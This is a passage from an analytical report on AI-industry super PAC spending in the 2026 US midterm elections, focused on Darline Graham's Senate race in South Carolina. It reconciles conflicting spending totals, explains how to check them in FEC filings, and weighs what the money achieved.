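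Rouhandeh's explanation fits that October spending best. Republicans needed the seat, the candidate had spoken up for data centers, and she was in danger of losing. She had taken the industry's side on its least popular issue, and her defeat would discourage other politicians from doing the same, though "ally" may be too strong a word for someone with three months in the Senate and no AI record.

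By the same reasoning, the network should also have spent money on Husted and on Republicans in close House races, many of whom had longer records of helping the industry. Sledge found that by 26 October it had spent nothing on any of them for the general election.

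## Why the published totals disagree

Within two weeks of Newsweek's article, other published counts of the pro-AI money behind Darline Graham ranged from $2.3 million to $4.8 million. The national totals differed even more. Newsweek reported that the AI industry's allies were outspending their opponents, while another tracker showed them spending far less.

### Five figures for Graham

The earliest and lowest figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, compares a figure from Transformer's tracker with one from the technology news site TechCrunch. The latest figure comes from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which adds up FEC filings by issue.

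| Date in 2026 | Spent supporting Graham | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | $1.2 million | Tech Influence Watch |
| 30 October | $4.5 million | Rouhandeh, for Newsweek |
| 4 November | $4.8 million | TechCrunch, cited by Gage |
| 6 November | $3.2 million | Transformer, cited by Gage |
| 11 November | $2.3 million | PaidForPolitics |

The totals differ mainly because of Building the Future, the network's newest super PAC. It isn't among the three committees PaidForPolitics lists on the industry's side, so the PaidForPolitics total of $2.3 million covers only American Mission's spending. Building the Future had reported spending $2.51 million for Graham by 1 December. Together, the two sums come to $4.8 million, which matches TechCrunch's figure and is the best available total. Newsweek's figure was probably right for its date, four days before the vote.

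Transformer's $3.2 million is harder to explain. Subtracting American Mission's $2.3 million leaves only $0.9 million for Building the Future, far less than it eventually reported, probably because the tracker was out of date. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept implies that the network had spent about $2.3 million on Graham's general election by 26 October. It had already spent at least $500,000 on the runoff. The filings would have shown a total of about $3.2 million in the last days of October.

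Gage describes the $3.2 million as "on FEC record" and the $4.8 million as coming from press reports. The later filings account for all of the $1.6 million difference.

Newsweek attributed the $4.5 million to "recent Q3" filings, which can't be right because a third-quarter report covers spending only through 30 September. Building the Future hadn't run any ads by then, and American Mission's total was still about $1.2 million in early October. At least $3.3 million of Newsweek's figure must therefore be October spending, which would appear only in 24- and 48-hour notices or a later report. American Mission may not have filed a third-quarter report at all, because it was filing monthly in the spring.

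Ad reservations don't explain the differences, because including them gives totals that nobody published. Building the Future booked $1.5 million of airtime. Adding that to American Mission's $2.3 million gives $3.8 million, and adding it to both committees' reported spending gives more than $6 million.

The $374,286 for Lindsey Graham doesn't explain them either, because Tech Influence Watch lists it separately. The tracker's heading for the South Carolina race could mislead someone reading quickly, because it gives a total of $2.1 million from PACs. American Mission had spent only $1.57 million on the two Grahams at that point, so more than $500,000 of that total came from other committees. Tech Influence Watch also follows the cryptocurrency industry.

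### How to repeat the count

Anyone can check these totals on the FEC's website. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint against American Mission includes the search settings its lawyers used, and the same settings work for a search on Graham.

1. Open the FEC's search for independent expenditures. Enter American Mission's committee number, C00916692, as the spender and Darline Graham's number, S6SC04437, as the candidate. Searching by surname could bring in her brother's money.
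2. Choose the 24- and 48-hour notices, set the dates from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026, and keep only the most recent version of each filing. Otherwise an amended notice and the original may both be in the total.
3. Add up the amounts marked as support, keeping the runoff separate from the general election.
4. Do the same for Building the Future.
5. Compare the result with the committees' regular reports, but don't add the two together.

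Using the regular reports as the main source means counting everything up to the last day they cover, then adding only the notices for ads that first ran after that day.

The notices are also easy to misread because each line gives both the amount of one payment and the committee's running total for that race. In June, American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed two payments supporting Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, of $101,980 and $118,636. Both lines also show the running total, $220,617. Adding the running totals together would give $441,233, twice what American Mission spent.

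Identical payments are harder to judge. Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* lists six digital ad purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Alex Bores, each for $294,142 and dated 15 or 17 June. They may be six separate purchases, or some may be the same purchase filed more than once. The transaction number on each line of a notice can help identify duplicates, though an amended filing might not keep the old numbers.

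The totals for Bores may differ because of repeated entries. PaidForPolitics puts the Public First network's spending on him at $15.0 million, and Stan gives about the same figure. Sledge's total for both networks implies only $13.1 million.

There is a similar gap for Aaron Flint in Montana. PaidForPolitics and Stan both put American Mission's spending on him at about $590,000, compared with $877,000 in an earlier count. The lower figure would cut the cost of each of his primary votes from $21 to $14. The trackers agree closely on most other candidates. For example, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives $747,550 for Chris Gober, which PaidForPolitics rounds to $748,000.

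Transfers between committees, such as those from Leading the Future to its two party arms, can also inflate a total. PaidForPolitics found that groups on the industry's side had given $47 million to other political committees, and it left these transfers out. Adding them to the cost of the ads would count much of the money twice.

The FEC's search of payments can miss recent filings. On 30 April, the Campaign Legal Center's lawyers noted that it didn't yet include a report American Mission had filed ten days earlier, so they used the report itself.

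### The complaint about hidden vendors

FEC records show which candidate an ad supported and how much it cost. They are also supposed to show who received the money, but the Campaign Legal Center argues that American Mission and Think Big have been concealing the recipients.

Its complaint, filed on 5 May, said that American Mission had paid 94.4% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group and that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, for a total of more than $10.5 million. Summit Ridge and Lantern were both formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses and had no website.

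The strongest evidence is the range of work Summit Ridge supposedly did. American Mission reported paying it for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and even banking fees. The lawyers found no other federal committee that had hired it, and only one other client, American Mission Florida, the network's own state committee. It seems more likely that the new company was passing the money on to established firms than that it did all that work itself for one group of clients.

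The legal question is whether the two companies were genuine, independent vendors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that a committee can't use a shell company to avoid naming the firms that did the work. If Summit Ridge and Lantern were only extensions of the super PACs, the committees had to report the firms behind them.

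Leading the Future didn't respond when The Intercept asked for comment in October, according to Bot Mutiny. The network has therefore offered no public defense against the accusation, which remains unproven.

The complaint doesn't dispute the totals or the candidates' names, so it gives no reason to doubt the $4.8 million for Graham. But outsiders can't easily separate airtime costs from consulting fees within that figure, or check whether a super PAC and a campaign used the same firm, which could be a sign of coordination.

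### Newsweek's national totals against the others

The published national totals don't even agree on which side spent more. Fortune (2026) cited Transformer's tracker a few days after the Bores primary, and Gage cited it after the election.

| Date in 2026 | Pro-AI groups | Groups favoring stricter rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | $22 million | nearly $28 million | Transformer, cited by Fortune |
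| 30 October | $29 million | $21 million | Rouhandeh, for Newsweek |
| 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Transformer, cited by Gage |
| 11 November | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | PaidForPolitics |

Newsweek's $21 million total for the AI-skeptic groups is lower than Transformer's count from four months earlier, almost certainly because Newsweek's total excludes support for Bores. PaidForPolitics reports that the Public First network spent $25.3 million supporting candidates, including $15.0 million for Bores. The remaining $10.3 million is close to the $11 million in support that Newsweek reported for all the skeptic groups.

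Newsweek's total rises to about $41 million after adding Public First's $15.0 million for Bores, $3.3 million from You Can Push Back and $1.7 million from Dream NYC. Another week of advertising could easily account for the rest of Transformer's $44.4 million. PaidForPolitics's figure is much lower because it counts only the Public First committees on this side and leaves out groups such as the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

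The pro-AI totals are easier to reconcile, apart from Transformer's. PaidForPolitics' $36.0 million includes the $8.2 million that Think Big spent attacking Bores. Subtracting that and adding Building the Future's $2.5 million gives about $30.4 million in support by 11 November. Newsweek's two party figures add up to $29.5 million on 30 October, so its "AI boosters" seem to be only the Leading the Future network. Gage also lists the Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates: Susan Collins, Mike Rogers and Ashley Hinson.

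Transformer's $27.9 million looks too low. Its spring total of $8.15 million for the pro-AI groups included the attacks on Bores, and the same method should have given around $38 million after the election. The $27.9 million is also only $6 million more than the total in late June, although the network spent about $10 million on the general election alone. The tracker may have been out of date, as it seems to have been for Graham. Or the figure may cover only spending in support of candidates, since it is identical to PaidForPolitics' total for that spending excluding Building the Future.

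Tech Influence Watch's combined total supports the higher figure. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the tracker had counted $55.5 million in federal races by mid-August. The total had reached $79 million by 5 November, according to Stan. If Transformer's $44.4 million for the pro-safety side is right, the pro-AI groups account for about $35 million. This is only a rough check because the trackers don't cover exactly the same committees, but $27.9 million would be hard to reconcile with that estimate.

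Comparing Transformer's two figures directly would therefore exaggerate the pro-safety groups' lead. Newsweek's comparison errs in the industry's favor because it leaves out the Bores race. That removed about $8 million from the industry's total and about $20 million from its opponents' total, enough to put the industry ahead.

### Does the $11 million include attacks on Bores?

Newsweek wrote that the boosters had spent $11 million "on Democrats", which could mean supporting them, attacking them or both. The party split depends heavily on which meaning is correct.

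In June, Common Dreams put the network's spending against Bores at $5.7 million. If Newsweek's $11 million includes that amount and all the Republican money is support, Democrats would have $5.3 million in support, compared with $18.5 million for Republicans. The Republican share of supportive spending would then be about 78% (18.5/23.8) instead of 63%.

The records rule this out. PaidForPolitics lists nine Democrats whom Think Big supported with between $592,000 (Greg Stanton of Arizona) and $1.4 million (Jesse Jackson Jr.) each. Support for those nine alone totals about $8.2 million, far more than the $5.3 million in the example. Think Big spent $19.7 million in total, and subtracting its attacks on Bores leaves $11.5 million in support for all Democrats. Newsweek's figure must therefore be support, and 63% is the right share for its numbers.

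Ignoring the support and opposition marks could lead to the opposite mistake. All $19.7 million that Think Big spent went to races involving Democrats, so sorting by the candidate's party counts the full amount as spending "on Democrats". Republicans would then have slightly less than half the total, and the tilt toward them would disappear.

The $8.2 million is best left out of a count of party support and reported separately, as PaidForPolitics does. Moving it to the Republican column wouldn't solve the problem, because attacks in a Democratic primary for a safe seat didn't help any Republican.

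### Which groups count as pro-AI

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First committee that spent millions supporting Bores, has a different label in almost every count. Transformer's tracker calls it "pro-safety", PaidForPolitics lists it under "stronger regulation", and Newsweek groups it with AI skeptics. But Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries* describes it as supporting Democratic candidates who are "pro-artificial intelligence industry". Tech Influence Watch describes Public First and its Republican committee, Defending Our Values, in much the same way.

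White's labels make some sense as a description of where the money came from, since some came from people at Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center also groups Anthropic with OpenAI. Someone worried about corporate money in politics may consider the two companies' disagreement over regulation secondary.

But the label is misleading as a description of the candidates, because it groups Jobs and Democracy with Think Big and hides what the two were fighting about in the Bores race. The tracker's list of spending by "artificial intelligence industry committees" even includes the Guardrails Alliance, which exists to oppose Leading the Future.

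Counting the Public First network as pro-AI can change which party's side has more money. Its committees would add about $18.9 million on the Democratic side and $7.9 million on the Republican side, leaving Republicans with roughly 47% of the combined total.

Gage thinks even a division into two sides is too simple, and splits the pro-safety groups into "AI Safety" and "AI Populists". The AI Safety groups, which include Public First, worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and support candidates in both parties. The AI Populists include the Guardrails Alliance, which has money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage says the populists want to make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that opposes it.

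This distinction helps explain Newsweek's finding that skeptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans. PaidForPolitics lists only $1.4 million in spending against candidates of either party by the Public First committees, the network that Anthropic supports, so most of the $9 million must have come from other groups.

Some much larger totals measure contributions rather than ad spending. Tech Influence Watch counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients, including $42 million for Donald Trump, $23.8 million for the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake and $75.1 million for Leading the Future. Leading the Future's $75.1 million partly paid for the ads counted in the other totals, so the $207 million can't be added to Newsweek's $29 million. It also doesn't show that Newsweek missed most of the advertising.

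### Newsweek's errors

Newsweek's article contains at least two mistakes. It calls Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, "Amy", and it places Representative Valerie Foushee in California, but she represents a district in North Carolina.

These slips suggest hasty editing, but they are weak evidence of errors in the arithmetic. The totals for Graham, Republicans and Democrats are all within about 6% of those in later filings, and all are slightly low, as expected for figures from before the election.

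The Newsweek article's claims about who was the "only" recipient of a given amount are less reliable. It says Ritchie Torres was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, but PaidForPolitics also lists Jackson, Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams above that amount. Torres was the only one of the four serving in Congress, so Newsweek may have meant to count only members with a Newsweek score.

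That reading doesn't make the matching statement about the skeptic groups correct, because one of the two candidates it names, Carlos De La Cruz Jr., wasn't a member of Congress. Newsweek may have left out candidates who lost their primaries, which would explain why Bores and Jackson are missing, but not why Bean and McAdams are, since they won theirs.

Newsweek's statement that Graham received over three times more than any other candidate also suggests that Jackson was in its data. Her $4.5 million is about 3.1 times Jackson's $1.43 million, but four times what Torres received. Newsweek seems to have calculated the sums from a fuller list than it used for the article's text.

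### What holds under every count

The table shows the party split under each method. The second row uses Citation Needed's totals for the Leading the Future network, and the last three rows add Building the Future to PaidForPolitics' figures.

| Method | Republicans | Democrats | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek | $18.5 million | $11 million | 63% |
| Citation Needed, support only | $18.8 million | $10.6 million | 64% |
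| PaidForPolitics, support only | $16.3 million | $11.5 million | 59% |
| With Building the Future | $18.8 million | $11.5 million | 62% |
| With the attacks on Bores counted as money "on Democrats" | $18.8 million | $19.7 million | 49% |
| With Public First counted as pro-AI, without the attacks on Bores | $26.7 million | $30.4 million | 47% |

Republicans received 59% to 64% of the Leading the Future network's support in every count that separates support from attacks. The Republican tilt disappears only in counts that include the attacks on Bores or the rival network's money, neither of which was spending by the industry's allies to help a Democrat.

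Without the spending on Graham's race, the Republican share falls to between 55% and 57%, depending on the tracker. Every tracker therefore shows a Republican tilt, and her race accounts for much of it in each one.

Graham was also the candidate the network spent the most to support, even on the lowest figure published after the election. American Mission alone spent $2.3 million supporting her, well above the $1.4 million for Jackson. She did not yet rank first in early October, when her total was $1.2 million. The network spent about $3.4 million more attacking Bores than supporting Graham.

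The two sides spent similar amounts, and opponents of the industry's agenda probably spent slightly more, contrary to Newsweek's finding that the boosters outspent the skeptics. With the Bores primary included, the Leading the Future network spent about $38.5 million, and adding the Alliance for a Better Future brings the total to a little over $40 million. Transformer's total for the opponents is $44.4 million, though it may include some repeated entries.

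## The November result and what the money achieved

Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham on 3 November. CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected the result by about 10 p.m. and called it a major upset. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so any Democratic win meant the margin had shifted by more than that in two years. Andrews is the first Democrat South Carolina has elected to the Senate in almost 30 years, according to WTMA's *History* (2026). She is also the first woman the state has elected to the Senate, because Graham had been appointed.

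Republicans lost almost every close race and some that weren't expected to be close. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking Senate seats in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The morning after the vote, with some races still uncalled, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. By some measures, it was the party's best result since Watergate.

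Alan Wilson held South Carolina's governorship for the Republicans on the same night. Andrews carried all three counties covered by The Sumter Item's *Andrews carries tri-county into historic Senate win* (2026), while the Democrat running for governor lost one of them, Clarendon, by 10 votes. Some people must have voted for a Republican governor and a Democratic senator.

That split is useful because the national wave hit both contests, but only Graham lost. The wave made the race in a safe Republican state close enough for smaller factors to decide it. Those factors could have included the argument over data centers, Graham herself, and the pro-AI money, which could have helped or hurt her.

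### How many close races the network lost

Accounts disagree about how many competitive races the Leading the Future network entered in the general election. Gage, relying on TechCrunch, says it entered three and lost all of them: Graham's, Aaron Flint's in Montana's 1st district and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina's 1st. Hashim says it entered only the South Carolina race.

The difference comes from when the network spent its money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the $509,000 it spent on Buckhout was for her primary. Flint's support began in April, two months before his primary. Sledge found that by 26 October the network had spent nothing on the general election for Republicans in close House races. It had helped all three become nominees, but in the autumn it spent money defending only Graham.

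The win by Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat the network supported, also complicates the count. Gage lists it separately from the network's wins in safe seats, which suggests that the race was at least somewhat competitive. But Gage also writes in the guide that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. The two claims are consistent only if Moskowitz's seat counts as neither safe nor competitive.

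| What counts as entering a close race | Candidates | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on it in the autumn | Graham | 0 of 1 |
| Having backed the Republican nominee at any stage | Graham, Flint, Buckhout | 0 of 3 |
| Having backed either party's nominee, with Moskowitz's seat counted as close | Graham, Flint, Buckhout, Moskowitz | 1 of 4 |

The first row is the best measure of the network's general-election advertising, and one race is very little to judge it by.

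Flint's race may be more telling. It was still too close to call the next morning, so a few hundred thousand dollars of late advertising might have mattered. The network had already spent about $590,000 to make Flint the nominee. It finished the election with more than $20 million in the bank but seems to have spent nothing to help him win the general election.

The candidates in safe seats won, as expected. Groups that back such candidates can report impressive win rates, and White used Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, to show how little those rates mean. A Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White counted wins in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and in 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

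Leading the Future's results also look worse when measured in dollars. It spent about $10 million on the general election, and most of the races it spent on were for safe seats. But perhaps $4.3 million of that money, or roughly 40%, supported Graham, who lost. That figure excludes the $500,000 or so it had spent on her runoff.

### Party predicted the results better than AI policy did

The rival Public First network, which wants stricter AI rules, had the same trouble with Republicans. The table covers the candidates whose results Gage and White singled out and omits most of the safe seats that the Leading the Future network won. Alliance for a Better Future is the separate pro-AI group that backed Republicans for the Senate.

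| Group | Republicans it backed | Democrats it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout | Won: Moskowitz |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lost: Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson, Roger Marshall | None listed |
| Public First network | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. Won: Pete Ricketts | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener |

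Of these 12 Republicans, only Ricketts won, while all five Democrats did. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, a Democrat with pro-AI support, beat Singer, a Republican backed by the network that wants more regulation.

One of the five Republicans Public First chose won, compared with none of the industry's seven. That difference is too small to mean much, and Public First's candidates should have done much better than the industry's if AI policy had been changing many votes. The comparison is also an imperfect test, because the districts differed and many voters wouldn't have known where a candidate stood on AI. Wiener, meanwhile, was running in San Francisco, where his party was never going to lose the seat.

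Public First had also done most of its spending before the autumn. It spent $960,000 on Marques and $263,000 on Ricketts in their primaries, and by 26 October it had spent only $1.1 million on general-election races. One exception was Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Rutinel.

The groups with the best record mainly opposed candidates. Tomorrow Together opposed six in the general election and the Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and Gage scores them 11 for 11. Ten politicians lost, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans running in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

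The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, so his race is better evidence than the other nine that attacking an industry ally might work. He may still have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

The pro-AI side tested an openly pro-AI message once, in Kansas. Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad for Senator Marshall that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost to the Democrat, Adam Hamilton. White took this as a sign that Kansans weren't persuaded. That's a fair reading, but the group spent only $81,000 on the race, so many Kansans may never have seen the ad.

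### Did the money fail?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Public First wasn't a neutral judge, since it had spent the year fighting that industry and most of the Republicans it backed had just lost.

The network's largest investment failed in the sense that Graham lost. It's much harder to say the advertising was ineffective, because nearly everyone who spent heavily on Republicans in the general election had a similar record. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's money backed winners, counting both support for the winner and attacks on the loser. These are its figures for the two parties' main congressional super PACs.

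| Super PAC | Party it helps | General-election spending in called races | Share that backed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
| House Majority PAC | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |

These scores mostly reflect which party a group was helping, so WinSenate's score doesn't show that its ads always work. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* (2026) gives Trump's own super PAC, MAGA Inc., a score of 1%.

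The scorecard also found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or about 69%. This doesn't prove money wins elections either, because groups like to back candidates who are already ahead, as Leading the Future did all year.

To know whether the $4.8 million helped Graham, we'd need to know how she would have done without it. She might have lost by more. We can't tell from the late October poll that showed the race tied, because much of the advertising had run by then.

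Graham needed the help. By mid-October her campaign had $610,000 left, and Andrews had raised more than six times as much as she had in the previous quarter, according to *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to Republicans, but its spending figures come from the Post and Courier, a Charleston newspaper. Outside groups had spent about $4.5 million attacking Andrews since early September and $2.1 million promoting Graham. Most of the money came from Security is Strength.

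With that help, Graham's side had outspent Andrews by roughly $3 million over several weeks, so she had enough advertising in the autumn, but she controlled very little of it. Federal law makes broadcasters offer candidates their lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election, and super PACs don't get that discount. The network's $4.8 million therefore bought less airtime than it would have bought for Graham's own campaign. Several other groups were also already advertising for Graham, so each extra ad probably did less for her than it would have done for Flint.

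Besides winning seats, the network wanted allies in Congress, and it gained some. Much of its autumn money went to supporting Republicans. But the Democrats it supported in safe seats will be in the majority in January, so the $11.5 million it spent on Democrats may prove more useful than the larger amount it spent on Republicans.

It also wanted politicians to be afraid of opposing the industry, and the election seriously set back that goal. When Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won anyway. White thinks Fairshake's power in Congress depends heavily on fear and that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Hashim makes the same argument about Leading the Future.

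Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a terrible one, so neither result shows much about the power of advertising. But Fairshake's strategy depended on politicians believing that the money had beaten Brown, and they can now just as easily believe that it didn't matter.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who is close to the industry's donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

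### Did it hurt Graham?

A stronger criticism is that the money made things worse. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece published by In These Times on 16 November, makes this claim in its headline, but its summary says only that technology companies and their executives spent hundreds of millions of dollars and, in large part, lost. The money backfired only if Graham did worse with it than she would have done without it.

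That could plausibly have happened because the network's spending gave Andrews a way to turn a policy position into a charge that Graham was working for someone else. Andrews campaigned on health care, the cost of living and corruption in Washington. A disagreement about data centers didn't fit those themes especially well, but millions of dollars from AI investors, spent to support a senator who had called for more data centers, fit the corruption theme very well.

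The timing counts against the larger version of this claim, because the race was getting close before the network spent most of the money. Wu (2026), in *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger*, reported on 17 September that some recent polls had made Democrats optimistic about a seat widely considered safe for Republicans. By then the network had spent at most about $1.2 million on Graham, and Building the Future, which later paid for more than half of the total, hadn't started advertising.

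Andrews could also quote Graham, who said "We have to have data centers" in a televised debate. The nickname "Data Center Darline" would have worked without the network's spending. The spending gave Andrews a website section about donors and a steady supply of new figures to put in it.

The same argument came up after the Bores primary. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny, but he still lost. The two races suggest that this kind of money attracts attention and gives opponents something to talk about if they want to. Nothing published about South Carolina measures whether that attention is worth more votes than the ads.

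Any conclusion here is tentative, but the money probably helped Graham a little through the ads and hurt her a little through the publicity. Both effects were probably small compared with an 18-point shift.

### Graham's own weaknesses

Graham had problems unrelated to who was paying for her ads. She had never run for office before August. She had been a senator for less than four months, so she had few of an incumbent's usual advantages, such as a record of securing federal money for her state or her own donor list, and her fundraising was weak as a result.

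She had also struggled in public. Raw Story, a liberal site that favors such stories, described her as "reeling" from her performance in the August runoff debate after an awkward exchange with a voter the next day. Her own party's voters had doubts too. She won the runoff by only four points, despite Trump's endorsement, a rally, and far more outside help than her opponent had.

Wilson's win makes these weaknesses look more important, because he was a Republican running in the same state on the same day without the disadvantage of being a newcomer. But people often judge a governor differently from a senator, and many voters in 2026 wanted to change who controlled Congress, which gave them a reason to vote against Graham but not against Wilson. So some of the difference between their results may have had nothing to do with Graham personally.

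Democrats also showed strength in South Carolina beyond the Senate race. WTMA reported the next day that Democrat Nancy Lacore had a slim lead in the 1st congressional district, around Charleston. Representative Russell Fry, who had attacked Graham in August for wanting data centers without local control, won re-election in the 7th. His district is much more Republican than the state, so his win is weak evidence that his position on data centers helped him.

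### Did data centers decide the race?

Koebler (2026) made the strongest version of this claim in *‘There Is One Fight’*, calling the election "a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, claimed only that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* similarly said the victories were "at least partly" due to Democrats using voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

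The best national evidence for any of these is the NBC exit poll that Gage cites, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major influence on their vote. That is a remarkable share for a subject that barely featured in the previous midterms. But a voter can call several issues major, and the question combines AI with data centers. The answers also don't show which way voters leaned, so someone who wanted more data centers to compete with China would count toward the 56%.

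In Blue Rose Research's earlier poll, AI had ranked only 29th in importance. It became a bigger issue over the summer, but the two results could both be true even if the polls had been taken on the same day, because people may agree that something is a major factor and still care more about grocery prices.

The local ballot measures are stronger evidence of what people think about data centers, because each dealt only with that issue. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures across 10 states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio.

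Merchant (2026) wrote in *A generative election* that all but one of these measures resolved to halt data centers, impose a moratorium or ban them outright. The same article quotes a Semafor report on a measure in Perry, Ohio, that put financial and operating limits on large companies seeking tax breaks. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

These places were also not a random sample of the country, because a measure normally gets on the ballot when people are already fighting about a project, and its opponents are usually the ones who organize. But that can't fully explain a result as one-sided as 40 out of 41. If opinion in those towns had been evenly divided, the industry should have won more than one.

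The measures are much weaker evidence of how people voted for Congress, because they let voters oppose a data center without changing parties. A Republican in Ohio could vote against a nearby project and for Husted on the same ballot, and many Republicans had opposed data centers all year.

Ohio is nevertheless the Senate race in which data centers most plausibly mattered, because Brown could attack Husted's long record. The connection between data centers and the result is weaker in South Carolina, where Andrews had only a few of Graham's debate answers to attack.

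Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to the Semafor report that Merchant quotes. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that Adam Hamilton won in Kansas as a religious moderate while Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan as a progressive. Opposition to technology companies is unlikely to explain both wins, given how different the candidates' messages were.

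Hashim judged that this was not "the AI election". Outside certain local races and ballot measures, AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes. The judgment is more persuasive because Hashim edits a publication about AI politics and had good reason to say the opposite. Two days later, Irwin and colleagues added that AI was probably connected to the issues that did decide votes: the economy, corruption, and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy.

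That fits South Carolina well. Data centers gave Andrews a local example of higher bills and of powerful companies getting their way. They may have won her some votes, and since the state's other top Republican survived, those votes may have been enough to decide the race. The same could be said of Graham's inexperience, her empty campaign account or Trump's unpopularity. The available evidence doesn't show whether the result would have been different without any one of these factors.

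### Money left over

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It told critics that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares", according to Politico, as quoted by Gage. Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might."

Twenty million dollars would be a reasonable start on another campaign, but the network will need more donors, since it reported no new donations in the third quarter. A large loss in its most visible race won't help it raise money.

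The super PACs' post-general reports, which were due on 3 December, cover the period when Building the Future spent most of its $2.51 million for Graham. They may not show who funded those ads, though. If the money came from Build American AI, Building the Future has to name only that nonprofit.

Early coverage of the filings focused on MAGA Inc., a much bigger spender. Trump's operation spent $471 million from the super PAC and had almost nothing left, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). MAGA Inc. had reported only about $44 million in independent expenditures, so most of the money must have gone to other groups or other costs. Republicans who had relied on Trump's fund will be looking for new money, and Leading the Future is one of the few groups that still have some.

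The industry has an obvious reason to spend it on Democrats instead, since they will control both chambers of Congress from January. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, partly to avoid upsetting the new Congress and partly to prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028. The Leading the Future network already has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and members of Congress it helped elect.

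Leading the Future would also find Democrats to talk to. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split several ways on AI. Progressives want moratoriums and worker protections, while business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements that require data centers to pay their communities. Another group would take rules already common in the states, such as the disclosure requirements in California and New York, and apply them nationally. This is close to the "national framework" Leading the Future says it wants, and the network already supports the final version of New York's law.

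Other parts of the industry seem to be staying with Republicans. Irwin and colleagues reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent political consultant who "oversees" Vice President JD Vance's relationships with donors. Choosing these directors looks more like preparing for a Republican presidential primary than approaching the new majority.

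A Democrat who wants the industry's help will also have to consider how it could hurt them in the next primary. The Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", and it can cite Gomez's defeat as one Democratic example. Some of Think Big's donors also paid for Graham's ads, so an opponent could easily use the group's support against a Democrat.
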